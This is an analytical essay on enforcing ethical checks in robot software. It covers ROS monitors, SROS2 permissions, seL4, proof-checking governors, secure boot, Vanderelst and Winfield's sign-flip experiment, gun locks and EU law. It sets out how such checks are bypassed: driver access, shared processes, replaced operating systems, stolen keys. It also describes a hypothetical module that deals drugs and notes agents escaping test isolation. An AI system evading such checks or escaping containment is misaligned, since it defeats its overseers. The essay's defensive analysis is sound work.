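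Defenders of the ethical substrate can reply that if a designer spreads moral reasoning through removable modules, somebody can remove it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted this about their own modules, and it can happen without bad intentions. If Illium replaced its robot's planner with a faster one from another supplier, the robot would lose every moral limit built into the old planner, and the company might not notice.

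The reply is a good reason to have at least one check that stays in place when modules change, but ethical reasoning doesn't have to be in the kernel for that, because a separation kernel can protect a governor from the other modules equally well. How well either design resists thieves depends on whether they can replace the kernel itself. The reply also doesn't address the problem Briggs identified, because a substrate depends on the same perception and planning software as a governor.

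## Can every action be checked, and can the checker be verified?

Moving the ethical rules from the kernel to a governor simplifies the kernel, but the governor still has to meet Anderson's requirements. Two of these requirements, that the check always runs and that it is small enough for people to verify completely, are in doubt on a real robot. Whether the check always runs depends on how programs reach each other and the robot's devices. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls ROS 2 the de facto standard for robot software, so ROS is a reasonable test case.

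### How messages travel in ROS

In the first version of ROS, a program called the Master puts other programs in contact. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues (2014), in *ROSRV*, describe the procedure, which would work like this for a care robot's planner and arm controller:

1. The planner registers with the Master as a publisher of arm targets and gives its network address.
2. The arm controller registers as a subscriber, and the Master sends it the planner's address.
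3. The arm controller contacts the planner, and the two agree on a transport protocol.
4. The arm controller connects to the planner, and the targets travel directly between them.

The Master never handles a target. A check inside it could stop it from connecting two programs, but couldn't inspect what they send each other afterwards.

ROS 2 doesn't use a Master. Each module passes its messages to a common library, which hands them to interchangeable middleware. The middleware is usually a version of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard, though Lee and colleagues note that the newer Zenoh has had the same level of official support since 2025. The middleware finds the subscribers and delivers the messages over the network. On a single computer it may use shared memory instead, so a check that monitors only the network would miss those messages. Programmers can also load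 several modules into one process.

### ROSRV: monitors between programs

The tool ROSRV adds a check to the first version of ROS without changing ROS or the robot's programs. It runs its own program, RVMaster, at the port where the other programs normally contact the Master, and hides the real Master behind a firewall. When the arm controller requests the planner's address, RVMaster can send it the address of a monitor instead. The monitor receives the planner's messages and can forward, change or drop them.

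Huang and colleagues tried this on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. Nothing in its software stopped it from shooting itself. They wrote a short rule, from which ROSRV generated a monitor in C++:

- When a message about the gun's position arrives, the monitor sets a variable, isSafeTrigger, to true if the tilt is greater than −0.45 and to false otherwise.
- When a message to fire arrives, the monitor drops it unless isSafeTrigger is true.

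In the demonstration, one monitor stopped the LandShark from shooting itself but still allowed it to shoot at the ground. Another stopped the vehicle from leaving a zone once it had entered.

The variable sensibly starts as false, so the gun can't fire until the monitor has received a safe position. But after one safe reading, the variable stays true until another reading arrives. If the program that reports the position crashed, the gun could turn towards the vehicle and the monitor would still let it fire. The rule needs to limit how old a reading can be.

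A more serious gap lies below ROS. Each of the LandShark's devices has a driver, and a ROS program wraps that driver. ROSRV checks only messages sent to the wrapper, so a program that can use the driver directly can still fire the gun.

ROSRV can also restrict which programs may publish on a topic, but it identifies them by their computer's network address. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't protect against an attacker who can run a process on the same machine as a trusted program. Illium's empathy module, COLT, could easily be such a process. Huang and colleagues suggest running mutually untrusted programs on separate virtual machines, with routing that prevents direct access, which in effect recreates Rushby's boxes and cables.

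Huang and colleagues had not formally verified ROSRV. To do so, they would have needed a formal model of ROS, a proof that RVMaster calls the monitors at the right times, and a proof that the generated monitors enforce the rules. The tool depends on the Master, so a version for ROS 2 would have to intercept messages differently.

### Access control in ROS 2

*SROS* (2016) introduced limits on which topics a program in the first version of ROS may use, by writing each program's permissions into a digital certificate. Its successor for ROS 2, SROS2, relies on the security features of DDS.

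SROS2 groups programs into enclaves, each with one set of permissions. According to the ROS 2 security documentation, each enclave has three files that establish its identity and three that establish its permissions, including a signed list of what it may do. When a process joins the network, the others check its certificate and permissions. A designer could therefore let only the governor publish arm targets, and let the planner and COLT publish only requests to the governor. Macenski and colleagues write that encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones.

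This comes close to complete mediation for messages, but security is off by default, according to the documentation for the 2026 release. Even with security on, a program with faulty security files starts without protection unless the designer has also chosen the "Enforce" setting. If that program were the arm controller, any other unprotected program could send it targets.

DDS checks the identity of participants rather than individual modules, and Lee and colleagues explain that all the modules in a process normally share one participant. If a technician loads COLT into the governor's process to save time, COLT gets the governor's permission to publish arm targets. It can also write to the governor's memory, so the governor is no longer tamperproof.

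*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that generates a permissions policy from a running robot, because writing one by hand is laborious and prone to error. But the tool records what the programs are doing, whether or not they should be doing it. If COLT is already publishing arm targets when the technician runs the tool, the new policy will allow it to continue.

The design has also had flaws. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes three that Deng and colleagues found in 2022, which allowed programs to keep access without authorisation. Lack of investment may be a simpler, practical obstacle. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73 percent of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 percent said they had invested at all.

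### The cost in time

Checking messages delays them. With more than ten programs on the LandShark, ROSRV added a few milliseconds to each message.

Whether this delay matters depends on the message. A request to hand over a cup can wait a few milliseconds, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* gives a rate of 100 to 1,000 control messages per second for walking robots. At the higher rate, a new message comes every millisecond, so a three-millisecond delay would leave each command three messages behind.

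Motor commands are also hard to secure efficiently because they are short. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that DDS security increased latency mainly for small messages, notably those of 32 bytes, because encryption and integrity checks add a fixed overhead to each message. Protecting messages in batches almost eliminated the loss of throughput, but a motor command may then have to wait for the rest of its batch, and a robot trying to keep its balance needs prompt commands more than high throughput.

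These figures support checking requests at a high level, where there are few of them and their meaning is clear. The system then only has to guarantee that the fast commands below the governor come from the right program.

### Actions that don't use a motor

The Ethical Substrate Requirement puts the layer between the higher-level software and the robot's sensors and actuators. If "actuators" means only motors, the layer will miss much of what a robot can do. In the drug-selling story, COLT could order the chemicals over the internet and find buyers by talking to patients. It could even pay somebody to deliver the drugs without its arm ever touching them.

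A designer has to list every way in which software can affect the world and find a check that covers it. For the care robot, part of the list might look like this:

| What a module does | Monitor between ROS programs | ROS 2 permissions | Kernel permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a target for the arm | Can inspect or change it | Can bar the module from the topic | Can't tell a good target from a bad one |
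| Writes directly to the motor's port | Misses it | Miss it | Can block it |
| Runs inside the governor's process | Can inspect the messages but not tell who sent them | Treat it as the governor | Treat it as the governor |
| Orders chemicals online | Misses it unless the order is a ROS message | Miss it unless the order is a ROS message | Can block the connection |
| Persuades a patient to buy drugs | Can inspect the words if they pass through ROS | Can bar the module from the speech topic | Can block the loudspeaker |

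None of the three is enough alone. The kernel can block routes that bypass ROS, but it can't distinguish an order for chemicals from an order for bandages, particularly if the module has encrypted the order. Designers could give the governor control of the network card and loudspeaker, and require every module to submit its purchases and speech for approval. The governor would then need rules about commerce and conversation, which would make it larger.

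A route is easy to overlook. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their agents had reached real systems from tests the laboratories had thought were isolated.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel has to close the routes around the governor, and a single bug in the kernel could reopen them. seL4 is the best evidence that people can build a kernel without such bugs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that a program's authority in seL4 comes from capabilities, which are tokens that the kernel stores and programs can't forge. Five of seL4's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor. If the arm driver is the only program with a capability for the motor's port, COLT has no system call that would reach the port.

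The central proof establishes that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification requires. Further proofs extend this in both directions:

- The machine code that runs on the processor matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- Programs can't change data without the authority to do so, and can't pass that authority on beyond fixed limits.
- The kernel can be set up as a separation kernel, with no flow of information between programs except where the designer allows it.
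- A system starts with its capabilities distributed as the designer specified.

A separate analysis gives the longest time each system call can take. This would be valuable on a robot, where a correct answer can come too late.

The kernel has around 10,000 lines of code, and by 2014 its proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. The original correctness proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse. The kernel's makers designed it for verification from the start. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, which they could translate automatically into the logic of their theorem prover, and then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. Proving an existing robot operating system correct would be much harder.

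Klein and colleagues state that their proof assumes the hardware works as they modelled it and that the hand-written assembly code, the boot code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. In 2014 the proof covered versions for two generations of ARM processor, but not the Intel version. Later work extended the correctness proof to 64-bit Intel and RISC-V processors.

The assumption about hardware can fail even when the manufacturer has made no mistake. Shen and Elphinstone, in *Microkernel Mechanisms for Improving the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware*, point out that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and that a malicious program can sometimes corrupt memory by repeatedly reading the rows next to it. Either error invalidates the proof's guarantees. They ran copies of the whole system on separate processor cores, compared them, and stopped everything if they differed.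 Their first target was equipment that can simply restart, such as a firewall, but a robot holding a patient would need something better than stopping and restarting.

The proof also excludes device drivers, which run on seL4 as ordinary programs. This helps contain a faulty driver, because it can't damage programs with which it shares no authority. But a faulty arm driver could still move the arm too far after the governor approved a small movement.

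### The helicopter trial

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4. The programme gave attackers control of a Linux virtual machine on that computer, but they couldn't break out of it or endanger the flight.

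This is good evidence for having a kernel protect a governor from other modules. The engineers had to separate the untrusted parts from those that could crash the helicopter, but they didn't have to verify or even trust all its software. However, the attackers were trying to break through a boundary, which COLT wouldn't need to do. It could send the governor a well-formed request to deliver a packet, and seL4 would correctly pass it on.

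### Verifying a moral reasoner

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted to formally verify the ethical substrate too. They write that adding ethical reasoning to the operating system won't make verification any easier, and call this "an acute understatement". They probably think the main obstacle is that very few people are trained to verify software.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest crowdsourcing as a remedy. DARPA was then paying for computer games whose players would unknowingly help produce specifications for programs. In his dissertation, Govindarajulu developed games in which players find proofs that a program meets its specification. Such games could help with a large proof, because a computer can check every step, so a bad player does no harm. They are less promising for ethics. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call producing specifications the easier half of the work, but specifying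 when a robot may withhold a painkiller is a moral question, and players can't find the answer in the code.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the logic, DCEC, as much more expressive than first-order logic. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. An automated prover may therefore search forever. One can limit the search to half a second, but the prover may then miss a proof that it would have found a moment later. A kernel like seL4 can have a guaranteed worst-case time for each call, but a prover for a logic this expressive can guarantee a response by a deadline only if it may stop without deciding whether a proof exists.

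### Making the module supply the proof

A footnote in the 2015 chapter describes a better approach than crowdsourcing, in which programs are rewritten to find proofs of their own results and only the small piece of code that checks the proofs needs traditional verification. The chapter doesn't apply this to the substrate's own decisions, but doing so would greatly change the problem, because a proof can be checked line by line even if finding it took luck and ingenuity. The seL4 project divided its work similarly, with people constructing the proofs and a machine checking them.

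Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, relies on the same division. The computer works out from the program's code what needs proving, so the supplier can't substitute an easier theorem.

An ethical layer could treat a robot's actions in the same way. To show how, let Pe(p) be short for ¬Im(p), so that it means "p is permitted". At six in the evening the planner asks to give a resident her pills. The layer holds these premises:

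| Where it comes from | Statement |
|---|---|
| Designers' rules | (prescribed ∧ four-hours-passed) ⇒ Pe(give-pills) |
| Medication record | prescribed |
| Log of doses | last-dose-at-noon |
| Clock | six-o'clock |
| General knowledge | (last-dose-at-noon ∧ six-o'clock) ⇒ four-hours-passed |

The planner sends this proof with its request:

1. last-dose-at-noon ∧ six-o'clock (from the log and the clock)
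2. four-hours-passed (from line 1 and general knowledge)
3. prescribed ∧ four-hours-passed (from the record and line 2)
4. Pe(give-pills) (from line 3 and the designers' rule)

The checker confirms that each premise is on its list. It then checks that each line follows either by joining two statements with ∧ or by inferring q from p and p ⇒ q. Finally, it checks that the last line names the action the planner requested. A programmer could write this checker in perhaps a hundred lines, and its running time depends on the length of the proof, which the layer can limit.

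If the planner sends the same proof at two o'clock, the checker rejects line 1, because "six-o'clock" isn't on its list. The result is the same whether the planner is mistaken, malicious or choosing its proofs at random, so nobody has to trust the planner or verify the software it used to find the proof.

### Refusal by default

This arrangement works only if the layer refuses every action that arrives without a valid proof of permission. The group's 2006 rule required such a proof, but the global test in the 2015 chapter works the other way round. It searches for a contradiction and raises an objection only if it finds one. The two policies give different results in several cases:

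| Proposed action | Search for a contradiction | Demand for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Give the pills at six | Finds none, so allows it | Receives a proof, so allows it |
| Sell methamphetamine, where the prover runs out of time | Finds none, so allows it | Receives no proof, so refuses it |
| Sell a new drug that no law covers | Finds none, so allows it | Receives no proof, so refuses it |
| Help a fallen resident, where the designers forgot to write a rule | Finds none, so allows it | Receives no proof, so refuses it |

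The second row applies if the layer treats an unfinished search as a pass. The layer could instead refuse the action unless it has evidence that the action is consistent with the rules, but first-order logic has no general method for producing that evidence. Failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove consistency, because the prover may have stopped too soon or may have a bug that makes it overlook one. In a proof checker, only a bug that accepts bad proofs is dangerous, since one that rejects good proofs just makes the robot less useful. Ruling out the dangerous kind is a realistic goal for a hundred lines of code.

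A small checker doesn't make the search for contradictions workable either. It could verify a proof of a contradiction, but somebody has to supply that proof, and COLT's makers have no reason to send Illium one showing that their product breaks the rules. If the evidence has to come with the module, it has to be evidence that the module follows the rules.

The third row shows that an action can be consistent with the rules without being permitted by them, even if the prover is perfect. Selling the new drug breaks no rule, so the premises are consistent. A check that required permission would stop the sale, because the designers never wrote a rule that allows a nursing robot to sell drugs.

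The last row shows the drawback of a layer that refuses by default. Every gap in its rules becomes an omission, and the designers of a general-purpose robot will leave many gaps. They could approve a few fallback actions in advance, such as calling a nurse, which any module may request without a proof. They might also write broad permissions, such as one for any slow action that touches nobody. These make the robot more useful, but each one could also allow a drug sale.

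Adding an exception as a separate rule can create a contradiction. Suppose the resident is allergic to the pills, and the designers add the rule allergic ⇒ Im(give-pills). The original rule still permits the pills, so the layer now holds contradictory premises. Instead, the designers have to add ¬allergic to the conditions for permission, and the planner then has to prove that she has no allergy. A blank in her medical record doesn't prove this unless the designers decide that a blank means "no".

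Contradictory premises are a serious danger for a proof checker, because a module can use them to prove anything. If a mattress sensor and a camera disagree about whether a patient is in bed, COLT could send this proof:

1. bed-occupied (from the mattress)
2. bed-occupied ∨ Pe(sell-drug) (from line 1)
3. ¬bed-occupied (from the camera)
4. Pe(sell-drug) (from lines 2 and 3)

Every step is valid. The checker in the pill example would reject this proof because it has no rules for ∨, but a checker for a logic as rich as DCEC would need those rules and would accept it. The layer therefore has to settle conflicts between sensors before it adds their readings to its premises. Designers can also run the 2015 test on their rules for as long as they like before the robot leaves the factory, and fix any contradictions it finds so that no module can exploit them.

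### Where the premises come from

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. In proof-carrying code, the proof is about instructions that the computer can inspect directly. The care robot's premises describe a resident, her medicine and the time of her last dose, so the software that supplies them is part of the trusted computing base, along with the code that turns "give-pills" into a movement of the arm.

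A designer can keep this part smaller by limiting which components may add premises. COLT should have no access to the list, and a general information-gatherer like GEN should have very little. The clock and the log of doses are reasonable sources because they are simple and engineers can test them thoroughly. Cameras are harder to test thoroughly, but without facts from its cameras, a robot could prove very few of its actions permissible.

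Even the simple sources can be wrong. If a nurse gives the resident her pills at four o'clock and forgets to log them, the planner's proof at six is still valid, and the robot gives the resident another dose.

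## Does the layer hold against an owner or a thief?

Anderson also required the check to be tamperproof. This is hard to achieve on a robot that works among people who may want to change it, often with nobody watching. How well an ethical layer resists them depends on what they want and how much access they have to the robot, and the two stories in the 2015 chapter involve very different people.

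### Carelessness, unwillingness and theft

Illium's chief robotics officer installs COLT believing it is harmless. A careless owner like this doesn't want to remove the ethical layer. Placing the layer in the operating system, or in a governor that the kernel protects, works well against this threat because the kernel keeps COLT out of the layer's memory. COLT therefore can't tamper with the layer, though the layer may still misjudge COLT's requests.

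Now suppose Illium gets tired of the layer because it blocks so many actions that nurses have to finish the robot's rounds. A consultant offers the company a copy of the operating system without it. Illium owns the robots and has the administrator's passwords. The layer can't stop a technician from copying the new system onto the robot's disk while the robot is switched off, because the layer is just a file when it isn't running.

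The terrorists who steal the NATO robot can do all this, and they can also open the case, take out the memory chips and work on them for months. They don't need the warranty, software updates or insurance that an owner usually needs. A court can also find an owner more easily and impose a fine.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that with an ethical substrate, the "trivial re-engineering" of the NATO robot "is simply not possible". Strictly speaking, this is right, because the thieves could no longer remove the ethics by deleting a few high-level programs. But they could still replace the operating system, which is harder, though probably not too hard for a well-funded organisation. The chapter describes no mechanism that would stop them.

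### The speed limiter

To show why high-level controls aren't enough, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare them to the speed limiters in cars. Many cars have one, but owners can often disable it without making the car worse to drive, and instructions are available online. They add that people will see far more value in removing the ethical controls from a military robot than in driving a car very fast. They conclude that they need access to robots' operating systems.

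The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well. A modern car's limiter is typically part of the software in the engine's computer, well below anything the driver uses. Owners remove it by loading an altered version of that software, so its low-level position hasn't protected it.

The example does show that a control is easy to lose if the machine works just as well without it. A robot's maker could make the robot depend on the layer. For instance, it could encrypt the robot's planner and vision software and have the hardware release the key only if the approved ethical layer is running. This requires hardware that can detect which software is running.

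### Secure boot and remote attestation

Secure boot is a method of refusing to start altered software. It relies on digital signatures. The maker signs a program with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this program. On a robot, it would work roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker writes its public key into the processor in a form that nobody can rewrite.
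2. When the robot is switched on, the processor runs a small program that is a permanent part of the chip.
3. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, the software that loads the operating system. If the signature is wrong, the processor stops.
4. The boot loader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel checks the governor and the drivers.

If Illium's technician installs a kernel without the ethical layer, the robot won't start, because the technician can't produce the maker's signature. The 2015 argument depends on this protection against an unwilling owner. The signature check protects a separate governor just as well as it protects a layer inside the kernel.

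Remote attestation lets another computer find out which software the robot has started. A security chip holds a number, r. Before each program starts, the program that loads it sends the chip a fingerprint of it, H(program), which in practice changes if anyone alters the program at all. The chip then updates its number:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(program))

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Software can't set r directly, so only the right programs, started in the right order, produce the right final value.

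Suppose a hospital's medication server has to check that a robot still has its governor. The server sends the robot a random number. The chip signs this number together with r, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares r with the value for the approved software. The random number prevents a robot that has been changed from reusing an answer signed before the change. If r is wrong, the server can withhold the patients' records, which makes the robot much less useful.

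Both methods depend on keys. Anyone who steals the maker's signing key can sign a system without the layer, and every robot of that model will accept it. An old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so the robot must refuse to go back to it. Both methods also check programs only as they start, so if an attacker breaks into the running kernel later, r will still have its correct value from startup. A verified kernel such as seL4 makes such a break-in much less likely.

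The methods also depend on the attacker being unable to interfere with the chips. A skilled thief may be able to make the processor skip a check by disturbing its power supply at the right moment. The thief could also remove the robot's computer and wire a different one to the motors. The maker could build motor units that accept only signed commands, but the thief could then replace the electronics in those units too.

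| | Layer in the operating system | Secure boot added | Remote attestation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Layer stays in place | No change | No change |
| Unwilling owner | Installs a system without it | Needs the maker's key or a flaw in the hardware | Also loses online services |
| Thief with a workbench | Installs a system without it | Has to defeat or replace the electronics | May not need the services |

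If the maker has encrypted the software, a thief who replaces all the electronics has a body without a program to run it. A care robot would then be nearly worthless, since most of its value is in its software. A military robot might still be worth the trouble for its armour and gun.

### One changed line of code

Even perfect protection against owners and thieves would not stop the people who write the layer from misusing it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how little they would have to change to do so. The experiment used two humanoid Nao robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player and walked to one of two positions on the floor that served as buttons. The other robot had information about which button was correct.

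The second robot had an "Ethical Layer", related to Winfield's consequence engine. About once a second, it considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each one, it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the human would follow its pointing. It then scored the result for each robot j:

q_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d_j − 0.25)))

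Here d_j is the distance in metres between robot j's final position and the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1.

The last step combined the two scores into a single value for the action. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only this step between their three experiments. In the table, q_h is the human's score and q_e is the robot's own.

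| Version | Value of an action | If the human approaches the correct button | If the human approaches the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Doesn't interfere | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The experiments were small, and the "human" was programmed to follow the robot's advice. But the result hardly depends on the number of trials, because adding a minus sign is enough to make a program that finds the best action for somebody find the worst one instead.

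Whether a layer in the operating system would have prevented this depends on who makes the change. The altered line was inside the ethical layer itself. A kernel could stop COLT from editing that line, and secure boot could stop an owner who lacks the signing key. Neither would stop the maker, who can write the aggressive version, sign it and sell it. The operating system would then enforce the aggressive rule as reliably as the ethical one.

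Vanderelst and Winfield were mainly worried about unscrupulous designers. They considered having each robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. They seem right about designers, who can build a robot without the check, but are perhaps too pessimistic about ordinary owners, who would have to defeat the hardware.

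They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs governance backed by legislation. Without that governance, they argued, developing ethical robots would increase the risk of misuse, because such robots need a detailed understanding of what people want and what hurts them. This objection is stronger against some designs than others. A layer that only checks proofs of permission, like the one for the evening pills, contains no model of anyone's wishes. Somebody who sabotaged it would get a robot without a check, but wouldn't get a new ability to manipulate people.

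### Guns that lock themselves

Whoever holds the signing key decides which rules the robot follows, so the layer gives no protection against an owner who has the key. The case for giving the key to somebody else is clearest when the owner intends to kill people, and the Rensselaer group has made this case for firearms. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) proposed guns containing an AI system that locks them when firing would be unethical. In their imagined version of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the attacker's rifle locks in the car park, while the police officers' guns continue to work.

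They tested the reasoning in two simple simulations. In one, the system proved that the attacker must not fire, because this would deprive an innocent person of the chance to pursue any future goals. In the other, it had to decide whether somebody could shoot the attacker to save four members of law enforcement. For this it used the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In the group's version, such an action is permissible if:

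- the action isn't forbidden in itself;
- the good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount;
- the person intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects aren't the means of achieving the good ones;
- the person would prefer a situation in which the action wasn't necessary.

The group's theorem prover took less than a second to prove that the attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to prove that the other gun must not, which is a long time for somebody under fire. The condition about intentions is a bigger problem. An officer who hates the attacker and wants him dead fails it, so the officer's gun would lock even though the people in danger need help just as much. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the system must be able to determine what the person with the gun intends, but a sensor in a gun can't measure that.

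They also respond to the objection that hackers could discard the AI. They propose bringing machine ethics down to "an immutable hardware level" and cite the 2015 chapter for this approach, although the chapter asked for a layer in the operating system. They concede that the challenge needs a longer discussion. Guns are a particularly hard case because a gun doesn't need a computer to fire. Like the driver who disables a speed limiter, an owner with a few tools could replace the electronic lock with a mechanical part and have a working gun.

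Another objection is that manufacturers may leave the AI out. The rifles used in the 2015 attack on the *Charlie Hebdo* office in Paris were bought legally in Slovakia, modified and smuggled into France. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that AI systems elsewhere in a "sensor-rich city like Paris" could have noticed the attackers on their way and stopped them. Unlike a lock on a single gun, this system would have to watch everybody in the city.

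Their proposal for cars is easier to defend because it depends on one measurable number and requires no judgement about intentions. A car could refuse to start if the driver's blood alcohol was above 0.08 percent. They note that drunk driving killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2017.

Zaid Al-Ali's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, for guns that lock only when aimed at blatantly illegal targets, such as children. He points out that the law already requires some machines to override people. Many countries require cars to have automatic emergency braking, and regulators require oxygen tanks to have valves that don't fit equipment for other gases. Al-Ali answers the objection that attackers would find other weapons by arguing that a policy should be judged by how much harm it prevents overall. A soldier who panics and aims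 at a child is unlikely to draw a second weapon when the first one locks.

This is a good argument for ethical layers in general. A lock that a determined thief can defeat still prevents accidents and impulsive acts, and those may be most cases. However, Al-Ali admits that the guns would sometimes misidentify their targets, and he recommends experiments before any legal requirement.

### Stallman's objection

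Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objects to securing a computer against its owner. Technology companies call their version of this "trusted computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman calls it "treacherous computing", because other people decide what the computer may do, using keys they keep secret from the owner. He warned in 2002 that companies could use it to stop people from copying music, reading documents in rival programs or passing evidence of wrongdoing to a reporter. They could also change the rules after people had come to depend on the machine.

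Part of this has happened. Stallman reports that Google's attestation service already prevents some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. He accepts that the same chips have innocent uses, such as checking that nobody has secretly changed a computer's software, but he objects to giving somebody else the power to act on the result.

The objection applies to ethical layers because secure boot enforces whatever rules the keyholder signs. A robot's maker could sign a rule that blocks rival companies' modules and call it an ethical precaution. A government could order the maker to add a rule that stops robots from helping protesters. The owner could not remove either rule.

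But when Stallman asks whom a computer should obey, he is writing mainly about personal computers, where the user and the owner are usually the same person. In the nursing home, Illium owns the care robot, and the residents are the ones it might drop or overdose. If Illium had complete control of the robot, the residents would have no protection against Illium.

A reasonable compromise would be to lock as little as possible. With a separation kernel, a trusted body could sign the kernel, the governor and the arm driver, and the owner could replace everything else. The owner would control most of the robot's software but couldn't remove the limits that protect other people. The trusted body would still control those limits, so the owner and the residents should at least be able to read them.

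### Who corrects a wrong rule?

Stallman, in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, proposes that users must be able to replace any software that somebody else can replace. An immutable ethical layer satisfies this rule because nobody can replace it, but a layer that only the maker can update violates the rule.

A wrong rule is very expensive to correct in an immutable substrate like the one in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides. Suppose doctors discover that a drug needs six hours between doses instead of four. If the rule is a permanent part of the chip, the maker has to replace the chip in every robot or let the robots keep giving the drug too early.

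A better design would make the checking program permanent, or nearly so, and let authorised people update the rules. But if the substrate had to approve changes to its own rules as well as to the modules, it could block needed corrections. Suppose the old rule forbids a second dose within four hours, and doctors now want the robot to give one after two hours in an emergency. The new rule contradicts the old one, so a consistency test would reject it. Somebody outside the substrate must therefore have the authority to replace the old rule.

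That authority doesn't have to belong to one organisation. The robot could require signatures from k of n keyholders, such as the maker, a regulator and a patients' group. A thief would then need k keys to install a bad rule, but nobody could correct the rules if n − k + 1 keyholders lost their keys, went out of business or refused to sign. If the robot requires two of three signatures, a thief has to steal two keys to corrupt the rules, and nobody can change them once two keys are missing. Requiring all three makes corruption harder, but then one company's bankruptcy could make the rules permanently unchangeable.

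Urgent corrections are harder still, since a committee may take days to agree. It might be safer to let one keyholder switch off a dangerous function immediately and require several to switch it on again. But switching off a function can also do harm if a resident depends on it.

### European rules on tampering and updates

Two recent European laws address parts of this problem. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software. It covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*, so it would include most commercial robots. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience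 Act* (2026). The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the law in July 2026.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect their programs and configuration against any modification "not authorised by the user", according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu. This helps against hackers and hostile modules, but not against an owner who doesn't want the layer and is also the user, because that owner can authorise the change. Manufacturers also remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. That would be difficult if nobody could alter the layer.

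The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further in restricting the people who use a machine. It applies from January 2027, according to Nemko's *New EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025). Its safety requirements include the following:

- The machine must adequately protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption.
- It must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software.
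- Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.
- If its behaviour is designed to evolve, people must be able to correct it "at all times" to keep it safe.

The regulation also requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions, which authorities can request for five years after each upload. The log could deter a company like Illium, provided the company can't edit it. Remote attestation would help, because an inspector could compare the robot's software with the approved version without relying on the company's records.

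These requirements concern health and safety, so they would support a limit on the force of a robot's arm much more clearly than a rule against deception or drug dealing. The requirement that people can correct an evolving machine also counts against an immutable layer, at least if the layer contains an unsafe rule. The European Union doesn't prescribe secure boot in these provisions, and it accepts that some of the objectives may be impossible to meet in full given the state of the art.

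The regulation would probably not cover the stolen NATO robot. The 2021 proposal for the regulation, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, excluded machinery specially designed for military or police purposes.

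## Can the layer check components that were learned?

Even if nobody can remove the ethical layer, it still has to check modules like COLT. An empathy module would almost certainly learn its behaviour from training data. An inspector who opened it would find millions of numbers and no line of code that determines when it recommends selling drugs.

### A neural network written as axioms

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that learned components are not an obstacle, because formal logic can represent any software module, including a neural network. They base this on "well-known formal results". The main one, which Bringsjord and Giancola give in a footnote to their slides, is that theorem proving in first-order logic can simulate any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out.

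The claim is true, and a single artificial neuron is enough to show how it works. This one multiplies its two inputs by 0.8 and −0.5, adds 0.1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. In logic it becomes two axioms:

- (0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1 > 0) ⇒ y = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1
- (0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0) ⇒ y = 0

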